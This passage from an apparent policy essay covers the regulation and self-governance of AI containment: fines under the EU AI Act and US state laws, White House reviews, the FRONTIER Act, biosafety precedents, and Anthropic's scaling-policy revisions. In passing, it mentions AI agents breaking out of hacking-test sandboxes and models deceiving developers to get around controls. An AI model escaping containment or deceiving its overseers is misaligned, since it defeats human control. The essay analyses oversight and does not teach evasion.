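New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine at 50% detection | Share of the $1.5bn needed |
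|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1m | $0.5m | 0.03% |
| EU, developer with $20bn turnover: $0.6bn | $0.3bn | 20% |
| EU, developer with $100bn turnover: $3bn | $1.5bn | 100% |

New York's fine would be far too small even if the state caught every violation. Companies do obey laws with small fines, because a violation embarrasses them in front of customers and gives plaintiffs an argument in court. But these consequences are hard to measure, and a developer in a close race may discount them. The European fine grows with the company, so it is about the right size for the largest developers. A start-up with a dangerous model and few sales would risk at most €15 million.

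### What the law asks for before release

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this group. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the computers that hold them. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

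The Act's weak point for containment is that it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the code, signatories should start assessing risks during development, but most of these duties probably do not apply to a research model that its developer never means to release, like the one in OpenAI's tests. Europe has the largest fine, but it applies mainly to products.

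California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

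Amodei describes all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic supported them because the dangers were not yet clear enough for more precise rules. Their main limitation is that each developer writes its own framework, so the state largely enforces promises the developer chose to make. If a framework doesn't cover the network connections of test machines, a developer that leaves one open may not have broken any promise.

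The Hugging Face break-in, which probably fell below the states' reporting thresholds, shows how much these laws can miss. In California, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far above the harm from four stolen code repositories.

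The closest fit is a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Those conditions are open to interpretation, and a company deciding whether to report would probably choose the interpretation that suited it.

Thresholds this high exclude most near misses, which are the best available evidence of weak containment. Covino and colleagues point out that even when an incident qualifies, the laws require little more than a summary. No federal law requires developers to report on internal models.

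### Washington's voluntary review

In spring 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have made developers submit frontier models for government review 90 days before release. President Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, The Next Web reports, over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version he signed on June 2 only invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

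According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after classified tests of their hacking abilities. The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A commentary on Mondaq still predicted that the review would be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refused would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

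Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes export controls on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that the company disabled the newest versions of both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time.

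Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Reuters later saw the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW.

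Losing its most advanced products for nearly three weeks must have cost Anthropic far more than New York's maximum fine. The letter may also have influenced a competitor. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is now voluntary in name only.

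The government had clearly found a sanction large enough to change a developer's behaviour, but used it to control who could access finished models. It gave much less attention to containment inside the companies. On the day Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests got back onto the internet. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the voluntary review applies from the start of internal deployment.

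Officials reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it. Developers that take part presumably know the terms, but outsiders cannot tell what would make a model fail or whether officials treat every company alike.

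### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

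As written, the accord fits the failures of 2026 better than the export controls did, because it covers training as well as release and explicitly includes unintended hacking. It would also give a worried employee somewhere to report concerns. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, and after June companies may take that displeasure seriously.

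The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By December 31, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene the board committee.

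The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they will audit against, and each company will have its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a developer with weak standards could pass its audit while a stricter rival fails its own.

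### Stronger proposals

Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough. The essay proposes treating frontier models like aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration before they can carry passengers. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

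In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) prefer to limit risk directly. Their proposal for the AI Futures Project relies on safety cases, which are documented, externally reviewable arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company was creating, and the law might require each company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. A company could choose how to meet the limit, perhaps by isolating its models better or using safer but less efficient methods.

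The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Democratic co-sponsors. It would make the biggest developers hire a licensed verifier to assess their precautions continuously and report at least every six months. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

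| Proposal | Who checks | What triggers action | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing on the aviation model | A government agency, or private testers that it authorises and inspects | Unacceptable risk in one of the four areas | The government can block or reverse the release |
| Monthly risk limit | Independent risk assessors | Estimated risk above the limit | Whatever penalty the government attaches to the limit |
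| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, which the developer hires and the Commerce Department licenses | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension of the model, then up to $10m a day and ten years in prison for defying the order |

Blocking a release takes away the gain from haste, so the regulator does not have to calculate a fine that exceeds that gain. The weakness of Amodei's version is its focus on deployment, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. In aviation, the FAA also controls test flights, through a separate kind of certificate. An AI regulator could similarly require approval for hacking tests that run with reduced safeguards.

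A company that stayed just below a monthly risk limit of 1% for a year would create about an 11% risk of existential catastrophe. If the limit applied separately to five companies and their risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 45%. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the proposal in about a week, offer the figure of 1% only as an example. They admit that risk assessment is subjective and therefore vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. No assessor today could reliably distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, so a company near the limit could always argue that it was below it.

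For that reason they would start with cruder rules. One is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, less than the share that still carried a 47% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. A third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

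Auditors could measure computing power far more easily than existential risk. But the 70% rule could work against containment, because a company would need enough outside customers to use all that computing power. The company would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to find more users for its models.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are modest, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A single violation would have to last more than eight years to reach the $3 billion in the worked example. The fine for defying an emergency order is larger. At $10 million a day and with certain detection, it would pass $1.5 billion after 150 days, and a court would have to order the company to comply well before then. The threat of prison may matter more than either fine, since executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

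In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it, and follow it with renewable orders of up to 90 days. The emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by making a copy under another name.

Without an emergency, the bill leaves much more to the developer. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases can justify a great deal of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers, who have strong incentives to release risky systems, would make the first decision. The licensed verifier would review that decision, but could only recommend changes or refer the case to the authorities.

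The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

### Capture and favouritism

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. AI regulation is vulnerable to this because the companies know the most about the technology and have plenty of money for lobbying. Several are already helping to write the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Anthropic promises substantial financial backing for its own proposals. Neither company is necessarily acting in bad faith, but a developer risks less by supporting strict tests if it expects to pass them more easily than its rivals.

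Another danger is government favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to a new model, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It notes that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. The controls may still have been justified, but the secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to judge.

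Both kinds of abuse are easier when officials can act without giving reasons. Amodei would restrict the power to block models to the four areas of risk and add protections against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders with reasons, tell Congress about every order within three days, and defend the evidence at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Courts could overturn a final order.

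The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of the June controls, because Lutnick's stated reason for them was foreign military intelligence, and a future official could avoid the new procedure by giving the same reason.

Private verifiers have their own conflict of interest, because the developer chooses which one to hire. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved inadequate precautions. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, whereas an insurer that misjudged a developer would have to pay. The risk of losing its licence is therefore a verifier's main incentive to be honest, and the government may hesitate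 to revoke a licence if only two or three firms can do the work.

Capture would be more damaging under the FRONTIER Act because the bill would stop states from setting their own catastrophic-risk rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that this ban has no end date. The Institute for Law & AI opposed an earlier draft but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. A weak federal rule that blocks stronger state rules could result in weaker containment than having no federal rule.

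### Small firms and unwatched ones

Tests, audits and lawyers cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a start-up, so regulation can protect established developers from competition. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller firms. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller firms unnecessary red tape. The Act requires published frameworks and annual audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. It requires developers to use licensed verifiers only above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

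These thresholds resolve the objection about start-ups but create a problem for containment, because a developer has to exceed both figures to fall into a category. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors and kept its only model to itself would have almost no revenue, so it would need neither an auditor nor a verifier. It would still have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders, but the government would be much less likely to notice that an order was needed.

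The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department can raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. A test based on a model's measured abilities, like the one in the June order, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rule covers it.

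### Hidden incidents and hidden models

A penalty for incidents, like heavy liability, can make developers less eager to find them. If the developer in the worked example responds to the $3 billion fine by keeping fewer logs, and the chance of detection falls from 50% to 20%, the expected fine drops to $0.6 billion and loosening containment becomes profitable again. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. A company that faced a heavy fine for each break-in might not have invited the investigator.

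Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment but not honest reporting. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach. It would fine developers for failing to report, publish or cooperate, but a developer that reports a break-in on time would owe nothing for the break-in itself. Reports would be confidential, and members of the public could also submit them. The bill's definition of an incident is much wider than California's, because any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if it injured no one. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define loss of control and a company might dispute it.

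But the 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A developer that never reads its transcripts may never reach that point. At OpenAI, the facts were spread among several teams for weeks. A rule requiring developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly would help more than a shorter deadline. Verifiers could enforce it, since they could get access to records and systems on request, and protected whistleblowers could report developers that broke the rule.

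Rules that apply only at release create a similar incentive to keep models internal. A developer could avoid the 30-day review, or Amodei's power to block deployment, by using its best model privately to write software and do research. This would limit outside access, which is one part of containment, but the developer's own staff would supervise the most dangerous model without any outside check.

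The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the other measures. Developers above the lower revenue and spending thresholds would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, and verifiers would assess internal use as thoroughly as public release. An emergency order could stop both internal use and public release. If an internal model faces the same scrutiny as a public one, a developer gains no regulatory advantage by withholding it.

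### When the risk is low

Regulation can also do harm by slowing useful work that isn't very dangerous. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens in a simple model of a race. Safe developers advance at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed, s, but each unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a personal setback that wipes out its winnings.

Suppose the race is short and the prize is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way. Two unsafe developers share the prize s times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps it with probability 1−p. They are better off than the safe pair if s(1−p) > 1, or equivalently if p < 1−1/s, and regulation would then make them worse off.

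Unsafe conduct can spread even when p is higher, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Averaged over both kinds of rival, and before allowing for setbacks, unsafe developers earn 3s times as much as safe ones, so others copy them unless p exceeds 1−1/(3s). Developers choose conduct that leaves them all worse off only when p is between the two thresholds, and regulation helps only in that range. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%, the same range that Cimpeanu and colleagues reported. If it doubles the speed, they are 50% and 83%.

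Taken literally, this would rule out regulation in the worked example, where loosening containment adds only a 1% chance of an accident. But Han and colleagues count only the developers' winnings as social welfare. Their results hold when a setback also hurts other competitors, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. In the worked example, loosening containment can gain the developer $2 billion while causing those people $9.5 billion of expected harm. Counting that harm can make regulation worthwhile at a risk far below 33%.

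The warning still applies to models that could do little harm. Amodei's restriction to four kinds of danger is a sensible response, and so is a high threshold for computing power, provided the regulator can lower it when necessary.

In Han and colleagues' model, an ordinary penalty may also achieve little in a short race. In each round, a regulator may catch an unsafe developer, who then loses that round's earnings. In one simulation, unsafe developers took over even though the chance of being caught was 50% in every round and the chance of a setback was 60%. The final prize was worth 25 times as much as a developer could earn from all 100 rounds of a safe race, so losing half the earnings along the way hardly mattered. Detection worked much better in long races, where developers depended on their regular income. If frontier developers believe the race will be over in a few years, a regulator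 that can only fine them for each violation will have much less influence than one that can stop the release.

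## Did rules and funding make biological laboratories contain their work?

Biologists have used graded physical barriers to contain their work for about fifty years. For much of that time, the US government has enforced its containment rules mainly by threatening to withhold research grants. Biology is therefore a good case for studying how people maintain containment when their funding depends on it.

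American laboratories now use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle microbes that rarely harm healthy adults and can work at an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist. Level 3 laboratories, where staff may handle the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, draw air inwards so that germs don't drift into the corridor. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Each level costs more and slows work more than the one below it, much as with the light, medium and heavy containment that Babcock and colleagues described for AI.

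### From a voluntary pause to a condition of funding

In the early 1970s scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biologist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violation of this pause.

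In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with containment rules that varied with the estimated danger of each experiment. On the day the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. When a later draft of the rules looked weaker than the Asilomar agreement, 49 biologists signed a letter of protest.

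NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment with biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were already losing influence over scientists.

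The guidelines were not law, but NIH made them a condition of its grants, and most of the money for this research was federal. LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers knew a breach could cost them their funding. By 1980 the condition also covered work that NIH did not pay for, such as an experiment funded by a private donation, if the institution received any NIH support.

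Companies that took no NIH money fell outside this arrangement. A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all research in the country, but Congress passed none of the dozen bills introduced in 1977 and 1978. Even so, companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to the NIH committee. Cook-Deegan writes that scientists complied at first because they feared the hazards, and later because they understood that a breach could make the public lose trust in the whole field. The threat of a harsher law probably helped too.

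### What happened to researchers who broke the rules

Early in 1977 two young researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes using a new plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. NIH's committee had approved the plasmid but the director had not yet certified it, and the researchers did not realise they needed both approval and certification. News of such decisions often travelled by telephone, partly because competition to clone genes was intense and partly because NIH's office was badly understaffed.

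One of the two, Axel Ullrich, had cloned the gene for insulin. Ullrich knew about the mistake by early February but carried on until he had confirmed the result in March, then destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. When the laboratory's directors announced the success in May, they did not mention the breach. A journalist revealed it in September. After investigations and a Senate hearing, neither NIH nor the university took further action.

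NIH could also hurt a researcher who had followed the rules. It held up Charles Thomas's grants for recombinant DNA work at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork, until investigators found that the laboratory's practices had complied.

A deliberate breach had more serious consequences. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the university's permission. A UCLA committee had spent a year considering a related proposal without deciding, which may have tempted Cline to go ahead. NIH withheld $162,283 and attached conditions to Cline's other grants. The government's Departmental Appeals Board upheld NIH's decision in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). The guidelines applied even though Cline had paid for the experiments partly with non-federal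 money, because UCLA received NIH support.

Cline also resigned as department head. Cook-Deegan thinks the main punishment was the damage to Cline's reputation, and considers it fitting if Cline had acted for fame.

Cook-Deegan knew of only these two violations of the guidelines, but there was at least one more. The Associated Press's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* reports that Samuel Ian Kennedy, at the University of California, San Diego, admitted accidentally cloning a virus in violation of the guidelines. Since the San Francisco breach came to light only through a journalist, other laboratories may not have reported theirs. Still, the known cases suggest that most researchers took the rules seriously, even when they thought them excessive.

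### Why NIH relaxed the guidelines

Fredrickson writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection. Such experts thought it improbable that *E. coli* K-12, a common laboratory strain, could become an epidemic germ. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments that NIH now considered harmless and reduced containment for others. A year later NIH lowered the requirements for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By about 1982 local institutions were handling what little oversight remained.

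The scientists asking for looser rules stood to benefit from them. Some of Asilomar's organisers later wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. But NIH revised the rules in public and kept them mandatory. In late 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. With hindsight, recombinant DNA research does not seem to have posed unique dangers, and Walters estimates that the episode delayed it by two or three years at most.

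AI developers could also relax containment as evidence of safety accumulates, but they would find that evidence harder to gather. The biologists were studying a strain that changed little from year to year, whereas evidence that one AI model is safe is only weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farmland near Pirbright in southern England. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health shared a site there with a vaccine factory run by the company Merial, and both worked with the strain that had infected the animals. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concluded that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains into the soil, and that construction vehicles had then probably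 carried contaminated mud past a farm.

The institute owned the drains, but Merial's waste also ran through them. An independent review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that people had worried for several years about the age of the pipes. The institute, Merial and Defra, the government department responsible for farming, had discussed at length replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. Defra also licensed and inspected the site and was a major customer of the institute, so if it had insisted on repairs, the government might have had to pay for them.

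The outbreak cost roughly £150 million, and the livestock industry bore about two-thirds of it. Some farmers whose animals never caught the disease sued because they had been unable to move or sell them. The High Court rejected their claims in 2009 because English law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses. Much of the harm therefore remained an externality.

The problem of the unchecked internet connection in Anthropic's tests also arose between two organisations, but neither had noticed it. At Pirbright, everyone involved knew about the pipes, and each could hope that someone else would pay for repairs. Better inspections alone might not have helped, because the site had no clear rule about who had to pay.

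### Accidents that staff do not report

A funder or regulator can penalise poor containment only if it hears about it. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared questionnaire answers from workers at a Brazilian institute with the institute's official accident records. Of 29 accidents, 13 (44.8%) had gone unreported. The sample is small and includes falls and crushed fingers, so the figure is a poor guide to how often staff conceal exposure to a dangerous germ.

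Data on infections have gaps too. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites an older finding that only 64% of known reports of such infections had been published. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* states that every existing list of these events is incomplete, at least partly because the underlying accounts rely on self-reporting.

The Canadian government collects reports of exposures as well as infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* counts 322 incidents in which staff were exposed, or might have been, and only nine infections. If laboratories had reported only infections, officials would have missed more than 300 warnings. The system still cannot show how many incidents staff did not report.

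NIH's current rules also cover near misses. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 must immediately report even a potential exposure, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published with a draft replacement for the guidelines. California's AI law leaves out most near misses. Under a rule like NIH's, AI developers would have to report a break-in during tests of their most dangerous models even if it hurt nobody.

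### Withholding money from dangerous experiments

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how a natural virus might evolve. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for new gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, as The Scientist's *dual use research* reports. It also asked researchers already receiving federal money for such work to stop voluntarily. A private sponsor or a foreign government could still pay for the same experiments. The US government lifted the pause in December 2017 after introducing a new review procedure.

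*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that the pause and the lapses of 2014 seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argues that the early NIH guidelines show self-regulation is feasible. Those guidelines combined self-regulation with a credible threat to withhold grants, so they are weak evidence for self-regulation alone.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were on antibodies.

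The permanent rules came 14 months later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims for, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. The policy also bars funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern. It keeps the 2025 suspension in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up their review bodies.

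A new review body will advise on borderline projects, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies will set up the body and make the final decisions. Reason (2025) points out that oversight fully outside the department that pays for the research would require an act of Congress.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. A hypothetical university might gain $5 million from a forbidden project while receiving $300 million a year in federal life sciences grants. Losing those grants for five years would cost it $1.5 billion, so even a 1% chance of that penalty, an expected loss of $15 million, would outweigh the gain. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. But officials may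 hesitate to cut off a whole university over one experiment, which would make the penalty less of a deterrent.

Scientists also complain that they can't tell what the policy forbids. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps treat disease. Researchers may also lose respect for rules that stop harmless work. Cook-Deegan thought scientists would have broken the recombinant DNA guidelines more often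 if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect.

It is unclear how much gain-of-function research moved to other sponsors or countries during either suspension. The evidence is better for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which federal rules effectively barred from funding after 1980. That work continued at private centres funded by patients' fees and donations, and the government lost its most direct means of influencing it. Pathogen research may be harder to move, because high-containment laboratories are expensive. The 2026 policy should make such moves easier to detect, since institutions with federal life sciences funding must report relevant work that others fund. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and the government says it needs new legislation to stop all such research.

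### Could a funder do the same for AI?

Frontier developers have no equivalent of NIH. Their money comes from investors and customers, many of whom benefit when new models come out sooner. NIH's influence has shrunk as private money has grown. According to Walters, American industry's spending on health research tripled from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, while federal spending roughly doubled to $13.4 billion.

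Commercial stakes were also much lower when the recombinant DNA rules were strictest. Researchers were competing to make discoveries first, and they depended on colleagues who would review their next grant application and hear about any scandal. By the time biotechnology became a large industry, NIH had relaxed most of the rules. Their history therefore doesn't show whether grant conditions could restrain companies with billions of dollars at stake. AI researchers may share the biologists' professional norms, but their employers decide which systems to run and can keep a breach secret.

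A supplier might be able to serve the same role as a single funder. Since so few factories make high-end AI chips, a government could make good containment a condition of buying them. Like the NIH guidelines, such a condition could cover everything a developer does, including tests of models it never plans to sell. But a government that relied on the developers' products might be as reluctant to enforce the condition as Defra was to insist on new drains.

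## Can AI companies bind themselves and one another?

People have good reason to believe a company's promise to contain its models only if outsiders would find out about a breach and the breach would cost the company more than keeping the promise. In the worked example, a breach would have to cost the developer at least $1.5 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill, or $4.5 billion if a rival had already loosened its own containment. A developer that stood to lose $3 billion would therefore keep its promise only as long as its rival did.

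A company can make it harder for itself to break a commitment by making the commitment public, or by giving some of its power to people who don't profit from moving quickly. How well this works depends on who can enforce the arrangement and who can change it.

### Nine versions of one promise

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the protections it will have ready when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for new protections. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

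Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recalls. From the start, the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

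The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also records a smaller change from May 2025, when the company decided that its current security standard, ASL-3, need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and reasoned that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. That may be right, but a company isn't tightly bound by a standard it can edit days before having to meet it.

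The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the implied pledge to pause. A board member wrote that Anthropic would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing protections. It had also planned to reach, on its own, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model weights, but version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

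Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded that laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative about the revision at first, partly because a company that publicly broke a pledge to pause would face far more scrutiny than one that published a report admitting to high risk. They came round to it because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. This is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it also implies that the original promise was weak.

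Later revisions gave outsiders a little more power. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent its public mission, has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic replaced its promise to show every ordinary employee the unredacted reports with a promise to show them to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of the contents and the company's growth.

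### The threshold Anthropic met in November

A model meets one of the policy's thresholds, on automating AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

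On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got METR's conclusion without the evidence. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

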